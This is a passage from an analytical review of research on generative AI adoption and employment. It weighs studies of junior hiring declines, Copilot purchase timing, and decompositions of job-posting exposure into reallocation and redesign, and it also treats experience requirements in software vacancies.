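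The 9% and 8% figures are hard to reconcile, though they seem to measure the same thing. Only about 500 of the eventual adopters had advertised for an integrator by the end of 2022, just before the 9% gap began to open. By mid-2024, when the gap reached 9%, more than a third still hadn't advertised. Most of the others had done so within the past year, too recently for the event study to show much of a decline. The decline in the event study can therefore account for only a small part of the 9%. If firms had been cutting juniors well before they advertised, the event study should show a fall before the starting quarter, but it doesn't. Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that the dates are imprecise, since a firm may use AI long before or after it advertises. But imprecise dates would make some of the decline appear before the starting quarter, and those earlier quarters are flat.

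The pattern across occupations is more consistent with an effect of AI. Between late 2022 and early 2025, junior employment at adopters fell by about 7% in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, after subtracting the same difference at non-adopters. Senior employment, measured the same way, kept rising.

### Hires, separations and promotions

Hosseini and Lichtinger also estimate how junior hires, separations and promotions changed at adopters relative to non-adopters from 2023 onwards:

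| Junior workers | Change at adopters | Average before 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hires per quarter | −4.0 | 5.06 |
| Separations per quarter | −1.1 | 4.15 |
| Promotion rate per quarter | +0.033 percentage points | 0.82% |

All three changes are statistically significant. Separations fell, which rules out a wave of dismissals. The fall may partly reflect that firms had fewer new recruits, who tend to leave soonest. Promotions explain very little of the drop in junior headcount, because the higher rate adds only about one promotion every three years at the average adopter, which has about 226 juniors.

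Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in junior hiring as about 80%, which is 4.0 divided by 5.06. That seems far too high for adopters, because 5.06 looks like the average for all firms, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. The average adopter hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so four fewer junior hires is a fall of about 27%.

The 9% estimate is roughly consistent with the changes in hiring and departures. With four fewer junior hires and one fewer departure a quarter, the average adopter would have about 17 fewer juniors after six quarters than it otherwise would, or 8% of its junior workforce of 226. An 80% cut in its own junior hiring would have made that shortfall nearly 30%.

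### The tasks in junior advertisements

Hosseini and Lichtinger's model predicts that AI removes simple tasks from junior jobs (displacement) and that juniors take over some work from seniors (reallocation). To test both predictions, they drew 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms and had a language model match each one to the standard O\*NET tasks it required. They then compared how often each task appeared before and after ChatGPT's release, within the same occupation at the same firm.

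A task's growth is the change in its share of advertisements, divided by the average of its shares before and after ChatGPT. If bank reconciliation appeared in 20% of an office's junior advertisements before ChatGPT and 15% afterwards, its growth is −5 ÷ 17.5, or −29%.

The first test is whether tasks with higher exposure scores declined more at adopters than at other firms. The second makes the same comparison for tasks that used to appear mostly in senior advertisements. If juniors were taking over senior work, these tasks should have spread into junior advertisements. The table gives the difference in growth, in percentage points, for a task one standard deviation higher on each scale, with standard errors in brackets.

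| Type of task | Junior advertisements | Senior advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| More exposed to AI | −4.1 (2.3) | +1.9 (3.1) |
| More typical of seniors | −2.1 (3.4) | −1.7 (3.0) |

None of these estimates is significant at the 5% level, which usually requires an estimate about twice its standard error. The fall in exposed tasks in junior advertisements is significant only at the 10% level. The difference between juniors and seniors on exposed tasks has similar statistical support, with a p-value of 0.07, or 0.049 when Hosseini and Lichtinger compare tasks within firms without holding the occupation fixed. These results lean towards displacement, but they could easily have disappeared in a slightly different sample.

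Hosseini and Lichtinger find no support for reallocation in the second test. That is a fair reading, but the test is too imprecise to rule reallocation out. The 95% confidence interval for junior advertisements runs from about −9 to +4.5, so senior tasks could have moved into junior jobs about as fast as exposed tasks left them. Managers can also give juniors harder work without mentioning it in an advertisement.

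### Adopters were already different

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) shows that comparisons can be badly wrong when firms choose whether to adopt AI. The study covers GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, at 5,414 large firms that already used GitHub to store and review their code. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and the company's licence records show exactly when each firm bought the assistant.

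Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023. The firms that later bought it had hired unusually fast in 2021 and slowed their hiring sharply during 2022, so they would have looked different from other firms afterwards even if Copilot had had no effect.

To get around this, Raymond and Dillon used the dates of GitHub's regular contract reviews. Large firms rarely buy software between reviews, because a purchase needs approval from their legal, security and finance teams. The contracts set these dates before Copilot launched, so the dates should be unrelated to a firm's hiring plans. A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review. It was also hiring about 51 technical workers a quarter, instead of the 55 it would otherwise have hired.

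Only about one firm in five had adopted because of the review, so those firms must account for the whole drop. Raymond and Dillon estimate that their hiring fell from 55 to 39, or 29%. The three ways of using the same data give very different answers:

| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Firms before and after they bought Copilot | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Buyers and non-buyers, before and after ChatGPT | −10.1% | +6.7% |
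| Firms with earlier and later reviews, after a year | −29% | No change |

In the first two rows, the hiring results suggest that AI destroys jobs, while the headcount results suggest that it creates them. The third row is more credible because reviews before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after its launch had no effect on the hiring of non-technical professionals such as accountants. Headcount didn't change because a year's missing hires are few compared with the people already employed.

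The fall was steepest for junior software engineers, at about 40%. Hiring of experienced software engineers did not fall, and separations did not rise. This is the strongest evidence so far that adopting AI reduces demand for juniors. But it covers only one product in one kind of work, and only firms whose decision to adopt depended on the timing of a review. According to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baird and co-authors linked the same product to more entry-level hiring of software engineers, so the result depends heavily on the method.

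These findings cast doubt on part of Hosseini and Lichtinger's evidence. Their estimate of four fewer hires a quarter comes from comparing the years since 2023 with 2018 to 2022, which include the 2021 boom, so some of the fall may be a return to normal. Their finding that adopters have fewer juniors is less open to this doubt, because the boom left Copilot's buyers with more technical staff than before.

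The most optimistic result is probably due in large part to which firms choose to adopt AI. *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) covers 21,000 US firms that use Ramp, a business-spending platform. Firms that spent heavily on AI increased their headcount by 10% over the next two years and their entry-level headcount by 12%, while light spenders saw no significant change. But the adopters were already growing faster than other firms and were more likely to have venture capital backing. A startup that had just raised money could have spent it on both AI and new graduates. In the randomised trial with 515 startups, learning to reorganise around AI raised revenue without raising demand for labour.

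*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) studies Danish firms that first reported using AI in 2023. It estimates each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022 and measures how far employment later fell below it. By late 2025, adopters were 11% further below trend than similar non-adopters. The shortfall came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and from reduced hiring. It was 25% in occupations exposed to AI and 7% in others, and was larger among young graduates.

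Humlum and Vestergaard found no extra loss of young workers at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Their records end in 2024, when the gap Bonin and colleagues measured at adopting firms was only about half its later size. But that gap is measured against a projection from two boom years, 2021 and 2022, which are a weak basis for a trend. If adopters grew unusually fast in those years and then slowed to a normal pace, they would fall steadily further behind the projection even if AI had no effect. Bonin and colleagues do not claim a causal effect. The best reason to think AI contributed is that the gap is concentrated in exposed occupations.

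### Do seniors gain?

In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, senior employment at adopting firms kept growing, but it had grown just as steadily before 2023, so there is no sign that AI helped. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) does find a gain for seniors. It analyses 154 million employment records and 1.25 billion job advertisements from 41 countries, and infers adoption from advertisements for work that involves generative AI.

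The main comparison is between foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI and similar affiliates of other companies. An office in São Paulo, for example, may start using AI because its parent company decided to, regardless of hiring conditions there, so local conditions are less likely to have driven both the adoption and the change in staff.

Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that, in data from January 2021 to March 2026, senior employment rose by 6.7%, junior employment fell by 3%, and the junior share of the workforce fell by 1.9 percentage points. In a company with 30 juniors and 70 seniors, such changes would leave about 29 juniors and 75 seniors. About two-thirds of the fall in the junior share would come from the extra seniors, so the share alone would make the juniors' position look worse than it was.

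The shift away from juniors appeared in countries as different as Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UK. Junior losses were somewhat larger in richer and more digitised economies, where firms can presumably make more use of AI. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also find that senior employment moved towards occupations exposed to AI. Their estimates suggest that junior employment moved away from these occupations and that overall employment grew modestly, but these two findings are less certain.

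The evidence that demand for juniors has fallen relative to demand for seniors is stronger than the evidence that demand for seniors has risen. Raymond and Dillon found no rise in the hiring of experienced software engineers. Firms filled as many of these posts internally as before and hired about 13% fewer people from outside. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's result may still hold for other occupations, or for firms that have had longer to expand. It could also reflect offshoring, if the multinationals that adopted AI early were already moving skilled work to their foreign offices.

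### Firms that use AI without advertising for it

Many more firms use AI than Hosseini and Lichtinger's test identifies. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 78% of the US firms said they used AI. The survey is more recent than Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, but most of the firms they classed as non-adopters were probably using AI in some form too.

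This "silent" adoption could hide part of the effect. Suppose AI cuts junior employment by 10% at every firm that uses it, and half of the firms counted as non-adopters use it without advertising for integrators. Junior employment would then fall by 10% at the counted adopters and by an average of 5% at the rest, so the comparison would show a gap of only about 5%. Hosseini and Lichtinger make this point, and they get similar results when they also count as adopters any firms whose employees describe themselves as integrators.

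But casual use, such as pasting an occasional email into a chatbot, may have no such effect. If so, the 9% applies to a small group of ambitious firms and is a poor guide to other firms that use AI.

Unrecorded use is less of a problem for Raymond and Dillon, because Copilot had few competitors among large firms before mid-2025 and companies commonly block staff from installing unapproved software.

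### Did firms cut hiring in anticipation?

Junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT's release, when the software could do little of a junior's job unaided. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that ChatGPT changed what firms expected of AI, and that firms stopped hiring people for work they thought it would soon do. As evidence, Hosseini and Lichtinger note that mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. They also cite companies that linked their hiring decisions to AI, such as IBM, which said in 2023 that it would pause hiring for some roles as it planned to replace 7,800 jobs.

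IBM made that announcement in May, after the decline had begun. Executives may also find it easier to tell investors about AI than about overhiring in 2021. The calls show that managers were thinking about AI, but not how it affected hiring plans. Hosseini and Lichtinger say that their data can't test the explanation directly.

Normal turnover is a further difficulty. In their model, a firm holds back on hiring to avoid the cost of dismissing people later. But about 5% of the average adopter's juniors leave every quarter, so a firm that expected to need 9% fewer could get there in about two quarters by not replacing leavers. It would have no need to start before the software was ready. Dismissal costs would matter only to firms that expected much deeper or more sudden cuts. Training costs are a better reason to hold back early. If it takes a year to train a junior accountant and several more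 to recoup the expense, a firm may hesitate to hire one as soon as it doubts the job will last.

The executives in the four-country survey give the idea only limited support. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, almost exactly the period in which junior employment fell. This doesn't contradict Hosseini and Lichtinger, because few firms in their data adopted generative AI, so a 9% loss of juniors at those firms would be only about 0.6% of all the jobs in the data. Executives might also not count jobs they never filled as an effect of AI.

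The executives' forecasts are more of a problem for the anticipation argument. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, and those in the US expected 1.2%. About two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring less, the same channel that Hosseini and Lichtinger identify. But if firms still expected such small cuts three years after ChatGPT, it is hard to see why the average firm would have held back on hiring juniors in early 2023. A minority with much stronger expectations could have done so without it being visible in the NBER averages.

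Managers' expectations are also a poor guide to what happens. In an April 2024 poll of 804 US hiring managers cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, 78% expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI, yet junior separations at adopters have fallen. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% in the following year's survey said it had. If firms base hiring on such expectations, some are turning away juniors they will later need.

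South Korea's leading technology companies have stopped recruiting new software engineers in annual cohorts and now hire experienced people as posts come up, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). Entry-level posts made up only 4.4% of the country's IT vacancies. South Korean workplaces have adopted generative AI unusually quickly, but total IT vacancies also fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and a slump that deep would hurt beginners with or without AI. According to the paper, a causal link to AI is hard to establish.

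The Copilot study shows that anticipation of AI doesn't explain all of the fall in technical hiring. Every firm in it had heard the same news about AI, but those that reached their reviews sooner cut technical hiring more. Something about having the tool or deciding to buy it reduced hiring within a year. Raymond and Dillon's method can't detect a cut that all firms made together in early 2023, because it would affect both sides of the comparison equally. But they find that technical hiring had been falling since March 2022, and they attribute at least half of the drop after 2022 to the wider slump in technical work. That slump explains the timing of the first losses more simply than a sudden change in what firms expected from AI.

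## Job postings split into hiring shifts and rewritten jobs

Studies of firms that adopt generative AI mostly count employees. They can show that a firm has fewer juniors than it otherwise would, but are less useful for showing whether the remaining junior jobs have changed. Wang and colleagues use US job advertisements to study both. They argue that firms adjusted senior jobs first, mainly through hiring reallocation, which means advertising a different mix of posts. They argue that firms adjusted junior jobs through a broader combination of reallocation and job redesign, which means changing the tasks in the posts they still advertise. If this is right, graduates may find fewer entry-level posts and unfamiliar work in those that remain.

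The argument, especially the contrast between juniors and seniors, depends on how Wang and colleagues divide a change in an average into parts.

### Dividing a change in exposure into parts

Wang and colleagues sort postings into 25,349 cells. Each cell combines an occupation, an industry and a seniority level, such as junior accountants in professional services. The average exposure of US postings is the average of the cells' exposure scores, weighted by each cell's share of postings. It falls if firms advertise fewer jobs in highly exposed cells, or if the jobs within a cell come to involve less exposed work.

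To separate the two, Wang and colleagues use a method that the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. Kitagawa wanted to compare rates between populations, as Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) explain in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*. One town may have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older, or because residents of the same age are more likely to die. Wang and colleagues compare two periods instead of two towns, and write the change in average exposure as the sum of three terms:

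- **Reallocation** = Σ (w₁ − w₀) × E₀
- **Redesign** = Σ w₀ × (E₁ − E₀)
- **Interaction** = Σ (w₁ − w₀) × (E₁ − E₀)

Here w is a cell's share of postings, E is its average exposure, 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later periods, and Σ sums over all cells. Reallocation is the change that would have happened if firms had altered only the mix of jobs, and redesign is the change if they had altered only the content. The interaction is the remainder, which arises because both changed at once.

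Suppose the whole market consists of two cells, junior bookkeepers and junior client advisers:

| | Share of postings before | Share after | Exposure before | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 50% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Client advisers | 50% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Average exposure falls from 0.40 to 0.34. The three terms account for the drop of 0.06 as follows:

- Reallocation: (−0.10 × 0.60) + (0.10 × 0.20) = −0.04
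- Redesign: 0.50 × (−0.05) = −0.025
- Interaction: (−0.10) × (−0.05) = +0.005

The interaction term is positive, so it makes the fall smaller. Firms took exposed work out of the bookkeeping posts but also advertised fewer of them, so the rewriting lowered the average by less than the redesign term.

Wang and colleagues compare each quarter after 2021 with 2021 as a whole. They include only cells with postings in both periods and rescale the shares to add up to 100%, so that new and discontinued jobs don't affect the result. This changes the total by no more than 0.0005 in any quarter.

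### The results at each level

Until mid-2023, reallocation mostly raised average exposure, because firms were advertising more jobs in cells that had been highly exposed in 2021. Redesign was close to zero. From the third quarter of 2023 both terms were negative, and redesign grew in importance. Wang and colleagues add up the size of each term from that quarter to the second quarter of 2025, and express it as a percentage of the three combined:

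| Postings | Reallocation | Redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0 | 39.5 | 8.5 |
| Junior | 60.2 | 18.2 | 21.6 |
| Intermediate | 47.7 | 45.0 | 7.3 |
| Senior | 70.8 | 24.0 | 5.2 |

Reallocation is the largest term at every level. The figures for all postings are close to those for intermediate ones, which make up 87% of the sample.

The interaction term is especially large for juniors. Wang and colleagues attribute this to firms advertising more junior posts in cells where exposure was falling and fewer in cells where it was rising. Both patterns make the interaction negative. In the example, suppose the exposure of client adviser posts had also fallen, from 0.20 to 0.15. The redesign term would weight that drop by their old 50% share of postings. Because their share has risen to 60%, the interaction term would add another 0.10 × (−0.05) = −0.005.

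Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that firms are reorganising entry-level work as well as moving it between kinds of job. They also split occupations into thirds by exposure and find that, within the most exposed third, exposure fell furthest in junior postings. That fits their argument, because the biggest change in junior work is where AI can do most. But average exposure within that third can also fall because firms shift hiring to its less exposed occupations.

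### Two checks on the result

Wang and colleagues use the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, first published in 1973 to study wage gaps, to show which characteristics of the jobs changed, which Kitagawa's method doesn't do. They first use a regression to estimate how exposure varied with a job's characteristics before ChatGPT. They then calculate how much average exposure would have changed if only the mix of characteristics had changed. This is called the explained part. The unexplained part is everything else, including any change in how exposed a given kind of job is.

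The characteristics are occupation, industry, seniority, state, remote working, internship status and whether the job is full-time. The results, which don't always add up exactly because of rounding, are:

| Postings | Average exposure before ChatGPT | Average after | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.404 | 0.389 | −0.010 | −0.005 |
| Junior | 0.435 | 0.419 | −0.011 | −0.006 |
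| Intermediate | 0.388 | 0.374 | −0.008 | −0.005 |
| Senior | 0.595 | 0.571 | −0.018 | −0.006 |

Changes in the mix of occupations account for about 90% of the explained part across all postings and are the largest factor at every level. The smaller factors differ by level. Internships grew from 10.2% to 11.9% of junior postings, which raised junior exposure slightly because interns' work is more exposed than that of other juniors. Remote jobs fell from 15.2% to 13.0% of senior postings, which lowered senior exposure because remote senior jobs are more exposed than on-site ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that employers calling staff back to the office could explain the fall in remote jobs without AI.

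The unexplained part is almost the same size at all three levels. If firms had rewritten junior jobs much more than senior ones, it should be larger for juniors. Wang and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of redesign, because it also depends on the choice of characteristics and the form of the regression. The two methods can also give different results. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that they are identical only under narrow conditions, and Wang and colleagues' regression adds up separate effects for occupation, industry and seniority instead of estimating a separate effect for each cell. Even so, the regression does not support the claim that redesign particularly affected junior jobs, though it does support the claim that reallocation was greatest among senior posts.

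The other check tests whether higher interest rates, which hit some highly exposed industries hard, explain the fall. Wang and colleagues repeat Kitagawa's decomposition within each broad industry, then combine the results, weighted by each industry's 2021 share of postings. With this method, a 20% cut across all hiring in finance would not affect the result. Redesign keeps about the same size and timing. Reallocation gets somewhat smaller but still turns negative in the third quarter of 2023.

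This rules out a shift of hiring from banks to restaurants as the whole explanation, but not a downturn that affects some occupations within an industry more than others. A bank that is writing fewer mortgages will probably stop hiring loan officers before it stops hiring cashiers, and that would also look like reallocation in this check. Wang and colleagues report the check only for all postings together, so it doesn't test the contrast between juniors and seniors.

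### How much the junior result depends on the interaction

The percentages in the results by level are based on the size of each term, regardless of whether it raised or lowered exposure. In the two-cell example, the terms have sizes of 0.04, 0.025 and 0.005, which add up to 0.07 although exposure fell by only 0.06. Wang and colleagues' formula would attribute 7% of the adjustment to the interaction, even though the interaction raised exposure. The formula also adds up sizes over eight quarters, so a term that raised exposure in one quarter and lowered it in the next would count both times. Strictly, the 52% is reallocation's share of all movement in exposure, up or down, although Wang and colleagues describe it as reallocation's share of the decline.

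This matters less for juniors, since most of their interaction term did lower exposure. A bigger problem is that redesign alone has a smaller share among juniors (18.2%) than among seniors (24.0%). The claim that junior jobs adjusted through a broader mix therefore depends on the interaction term, which varies with the starting point used in the calculation.

In their lecture slides *Decomposition methods*, Giesecke and Jann write out the three-part split from each group's viewpoint in turn, and the interaction changes sign. The same happens with two periods, and neither period is a more correct starting point. Starting from the later period in the two-cell example, reallocation is −0.035, redesign is −0.02 and the interaction is −0.005. The total is still −0.06, but the interaction now adds to the fall instead of reducing it.

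Analysts often avoid the problem by splitting the interaction equally between the other two terms. Wang and colleagues do this in an appendix, but only for all postings combined, so comparing levels requires a rough calculation. The table below assumes that all three terms lowered exposure in every quarter. It shows redesign's share of the fall when the interaction goes entirely to reallocation, is split equally, or goes entirely to redesign.

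| Treatment of the interaction | Redesign's share, junior | Redesign's share, senior |
|---|---|---|
| All to reallocation | 18% | 24% |
| Split equally | 29% | 27% |
| All to redesign | 40% | 29% |

With an equal split, the division between reallocation and redesign is about 71 to 29 for juniors and 73 to 27 for seniors, so the two groups barely differ. The last row is the most favourable to Wang and colleagues. It weights the change in each kind of job by how often firms advertise that job now rather than in 2021, which is reasonable because someone looking for a first job in 2025 would care more about the current mix.

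A larger share doesn't necessarily mean a larger change. Average exposure fell by 0.024 for seniors and 0.016 for juniors. If the shares in the table apply to those falls, redesign lowered senior exposure at least as much as junior exposure in all three rows. In the last row, it lowered exposure by about 0.007 for seniors and 0.006 for juniors.

Chance could also affect the shares, and Wang and colleagues' table has no margins of error. They sample 5% of postings, so a cell with 20 postings in a half-year contributes only one. The shares in small cells will vary randomly, and ignoring the signs of the changes makes this variation look like adjustment. But noise alone probably doesn't explain the junior interaction, because the senior sample is slightly smaller and its interaction is only 5%. Junior postings do seem to differ in some way, though it may not be in how much they were rewritten.

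### A small change that began before ChatGPT

Average exposure fell from 0.404 to 0.389, a drop of less than 4%. If a typical advertisement listed ten equally important tasks, this would be like removing one directly exposed task from about one advertisement in seven. Redesign accounts for about 40% of the fall, so employers would have rewritten only about one advertisement in 17 this way. Small early changes can grow, but a change of this size could also easily happen by accident.

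The quarterly figures make the timing look less orderly than the before-and-after averages do:

| Quarter | Average exposure compared with 2021 |
|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | +0.017 |
| Q4 2022 | +0.003 |
| Q2 2023 | −0.002 |
| Q3 2023 | −0.018 |
| Q3 2024 | −0.006 |
| Q2 2025 | −0.020 |

Exposure fell by 0.014 during 2022, almost as much as the gap between the averages before and after ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it can't have caused much of that year's drop.

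Exposure then dropped by 0.016 in the third quarter of 2023. Wang and colleagues note that AI products for companies, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, were becoming available around then, though they don't attribute the break to any one product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise at the end of August, so few companies could have bought it, tried it and rewritten their job advertisements by the end of September. A year later, about three-quarters of the drop had reversed, but exposure then fell to its lowest point at the end of the data. Firms that were steadily redesigning work around AI would be unlikely to produce that pattern, although some could have reacted hastily and then changed their minds.

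A change in data processing doesn't explain the drop either. In November 2023, Lightcast improved its method for removing duplicates and revised its past counts, by at most 2.9% for any month in 2023. To lower average exposure by 0.016, the removed postings would have needed scores more than 0.5 above the average, which is implausible for such a broad set of jobs. Seasonal hiring doesn't explain the drop, because there was no similar one in the third quarter of 2024.

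The timing is a more serious problem for the senior results. Reallocation among senior postings turned negative in the second quarter of 2022, two quarters before ChatGPT's release. Wang and colleagues describe this as senior jobs adjusting earlier, which is accurate as a description, but firms can't have been responding to a product that didn't exist. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, which fits the timing much better.

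The early start also affects the later results, because Wang and colleagues measure every quarter against 2021. A change in the mix of senior posts that happened in 2022 and persisted would still count as reallocation in 2025, so part of the 70.8% may come from a shift that had nothing to do with generative AI. Measuring each level against late 2022 would show how much reallocation came afterwards.

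Redesign looks more like a response to AI than the hiring shifts do, because its effect on exposure was close to zero until mid-2023. Job content was already changing before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) compares O\*NET's task lists for 2018 and 2022 and finds changes in about 46% of occupations. The true share may be higher, because O\*NET surveys each occupation only about every five years and some of the unchanged lists may just be out of date. But exposure within Wang and colleagues' cells didn't fall in 2022, when firms were making these ordinary changes, and began to fall only after mid-2023.

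### Whether employers rewrote the jobs

The redesign term measures the average exposure of advertisements in a cell, which can change even if no employer rewrites a posting. Suppose large accounting firms advertise highly exposed junior posts and small ones advertise less exposed posts under the same occupation code. If the large firms stop recruiting, the average for junior accountants falls, and the fall counts as redesign. Wang and colleagues get similar results using only cells that appear in every quarter, but the employers within those cells can still change. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared advertisements from the same firm and found only weak signs that exposed tasks were disappearing from junior posts at firms that adopted AI.

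How much this matters depends on the occupation. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) score the tasks and requirements in 752.6 million Chinese job advertisements. The average exposure of production workers' tasks rises from below 0.2 in the worst-paid posts to about 0.48 in well-paid ones, which involve documenting quality and coordinating processes rather than assembly. A shift in hiring towards worse-paid production posts would therefore lower exposure a lot, even if no job were redesigned. A similar shift would matter less for accountants. Their tasks also change with pay, and bookkeeping drops from 68% to 49% of the tasks mentioned, but their exposure barely changes.

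The seniority labels can create the same confusion. Because "Intermediate" is Lightcast's default label, that group contains many unmarked junior and senior posts. Suppose that one in five "intermediate" postings in a cell is really senior, and that these postings have exposure scores 0.1 higher than the rest. If employers cut back on senior hiring and the proportion drops to one in ten, the cell's average falls by 0.01. That 0.01 would all count as redesign, and it would account for most of the 0.014 fall in intermediate exposure. The intermediate group is also where Wang and colleagues find the most redesign, and it largely determines the 39.5% figure for the whole market.

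The junior and senior groups are cleaner but may be unusual, since together they make up only 13% of postings. If employers reword job titles, the junior group changes even when hiring doesn't.

Errors in occupation codes also make it harder to tell hiring shifts from rewritten jobs. In *Changes to O\*NET SOC 2019 classification on US job postings*, Lightcast estimates that its older classifier is over 80% accurate and its newer one close to 90%. If firms replace bookkeepers with client advisers and some of the adviser postings are coded as bookkeeping, bookkeeping will appear to have become less exposed, and a hiring shift will be counted as a rewritten job.

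Employers may also have changed the text of an advertisement without changing the job, because a manager who asks a chatbot to draft it may get a different list of duties. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched 304 million job postings for signs of AI-written text and found it in about 3–4% of all postings on LinkedIn. Among small firms the figure peaked at 6–10% in July 2023, at the start of the quarter when exposure dropped.

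AI-written text probably isn't the main cause of the drop of about 0.006 in average exposure attributed to redesign. Only 3–4% of postings contained such text, so those postings would need to score about 0.17 lower than before to explain the drop. That is more than the gap between junior and senior postings. However, Liang and colleagues' job data end in October 2023, and they note that newer AI text is harder to detect, so its effect could have grown since.

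### Evidence from other job advertisements

Chen and colleagues provide the closest outside test, because they also separate changes in the mix of jobs from changes within them. From late 2023 to April 2026, the average exposure of advertised work on three large Chinese recruitment platforms fell by 0.012, or about 3%, which is similar to the US fall. They calculated that exposure would have risen by 0.012 if every occupation had kept its late-2023 weight. The changing mix of occupations therefore lowered exposure by 0.024, and changes within occupations offset half of that. The result was almost the same when they held constant the weights of 22,338 combinations of occupation and industry, which closely match Wang and colleagues' cells without the seniority levels.

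Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by following tasks instead of occupations. They sorted tasks into 697 groups and asked why the more exposed groups' share of mentions in job advertisements grew more slowly. This could happen because firms advertised fewer jobs in the occupations that use those tasks, or because advertisements in those occupations mentioned the tasks less. For each 0.1 of extra exposure, a group's share of mentions grew about 7 percentage points less because of the changing mix of occupations. Changes within occupations accounted for about 0.1 points, so there was no sign that employers were removing exposed tasks from the jobs they kept advertising.

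Chen and colleagues agree with Wang and colleagues on reallocation but not on redesign. China's property slump and different pattern of AI use could explain the disagreement, although Chen and colleagues still find the fall in exposure after excluding property, construction and technology. The Chinese comparison also starts in the last quarter of 2023, just after the sharp US drop. But Wang and colleagues find that redesign kept growing after that, so the later start can't fully explain why Chen and colleagues find no redesign.

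Chen and colleagues also match each posting to a fixed catalogue of 44,479 tasks, each with a fixed score, whereas Wang and colleagues use language models to list and score the tasks afresh for every posting. Wang and colleagues' method can pick up subtler changes in a job, but it is also more sensitive to changes in how employers write. Running both methods on the same postings would show which explanation is right. Chen and colleagues don't divide their trends by seniority, so their results don't test the claim about juniors and seniors.

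Other US evidence suggests that employers did change the skills they asked for. *Skill Deprioritization*, a 2026 article in *Management Science*, follows 1,820 listed US companies for a year before and after ChatGPT's release. It compares demand for skills used in organising other people's work at companies with more and less exposed workforces. At the more exposed companies, demand fell by 21.3% for coordination skills and by 23% for skills in dividing up tasks. Demand for skills in resolving conflicts and assigning people to tasks did not change significantly.

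Managers do much of this work, which gives some reason to expect that senior jobs will be redesigned as well as junior ones. But a company can reduce its demand for coordination skills by advertising for fewer project managers or by dropping coordination from its remaining advertisements, and the study doesn't separate the two. The article presents its findings as early signals of what companies expected from AI, not as evidence that they had already reorganised.

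### Advertised jobs and actual jobs

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that postings record what employers say they want and don't directly measure the work people then do. An accounting office might drop bank reconciliation from its advertisements for junior jobs because software now does it, because an existing employee took it over, or because the partners think applicants will find it dull. The Greater London Authority, which uses Lightcast data to track London's labour market, warns that the number of online advertisements is not a direct measure of demand for labour. The number can rise just because more employers recruit online, and advertisements can stay up after someone has filled the job.

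The decomposition also leaves out the number of jobs. It uses each cell's share of postings, so if firms halved their junior vacancies in every occupation and industry, the junior results would not change. A firm that stopped hiring juniors altogether would drop out of the junior averages. Wang and colleagues' results therefore can't show whether demand has moved up or down the job ladder.

The best-supported finding is that job postings have shifted away from occupations exposed to AI. Both of the paper's methods show this at every level, and Chen and colleagues also find it in China. Measured exposure also fell within US cells, and the timing makes AI a plausible cause, but it is uncertain how much of the fall came from employers rewriting jobs. The least secure claim is that junior and senior jobs adjust in different ways. Reallocation accounts for most of the change at both levels, and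 splitting the interaction term equally leaves almost no difference between the levels.

Researchers could test that claim more directly with employer records, by following the same firms' advertisements for the same junior and senior posts and linking them to the people hired and the work they did. Wang and colleagues suggest making this link in future work. The linked records would show whether a junior accountant hired in 2025 does a different job from one hired in 2021, and whether the senior accountant's job has changed less.

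## Experience, qualifications and pay at each level

Employers can ask applicants for junior jobs to have more experience, accept different qualifications or offer less money, all without cutting the number of juniors or rewriting their tasks. The most detailed evidence on experience comes from software development, and much of the evidence on qualifications and pay comes from a single study of US workers.

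### More experience under the same job title

Modestino and Cheng, working with Samuel Westby, studied 5.7 million US vacancies for software developers, which Lightcast collected between January 2019 and March 2025. They called a vacancy junior if it asked for three years' experience or less and senior if it asked for four or more, and left out vacancies that gave no figure. They used difference-in-differences to compare junior and senior vacancies in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release.

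Junior vacancies fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones. The fall was still 11% to 13% when compared with the same gap in other computing and mathematical occupations. Mechanical engineering, which requires similar education but more hands-on work, showed no clear break. This is evidence against a general turn away from junior technical staff, but a slump specific to software could still explain the fall. Vacancies in the main sample fell by 58% between October 2022 and October 2023, and earlier research by Modestino found that employers ask for more when applicants are plentiful. The paper reports that junior vacancies were already shrinking relative to senior ones, in every industry, from mid-2022.

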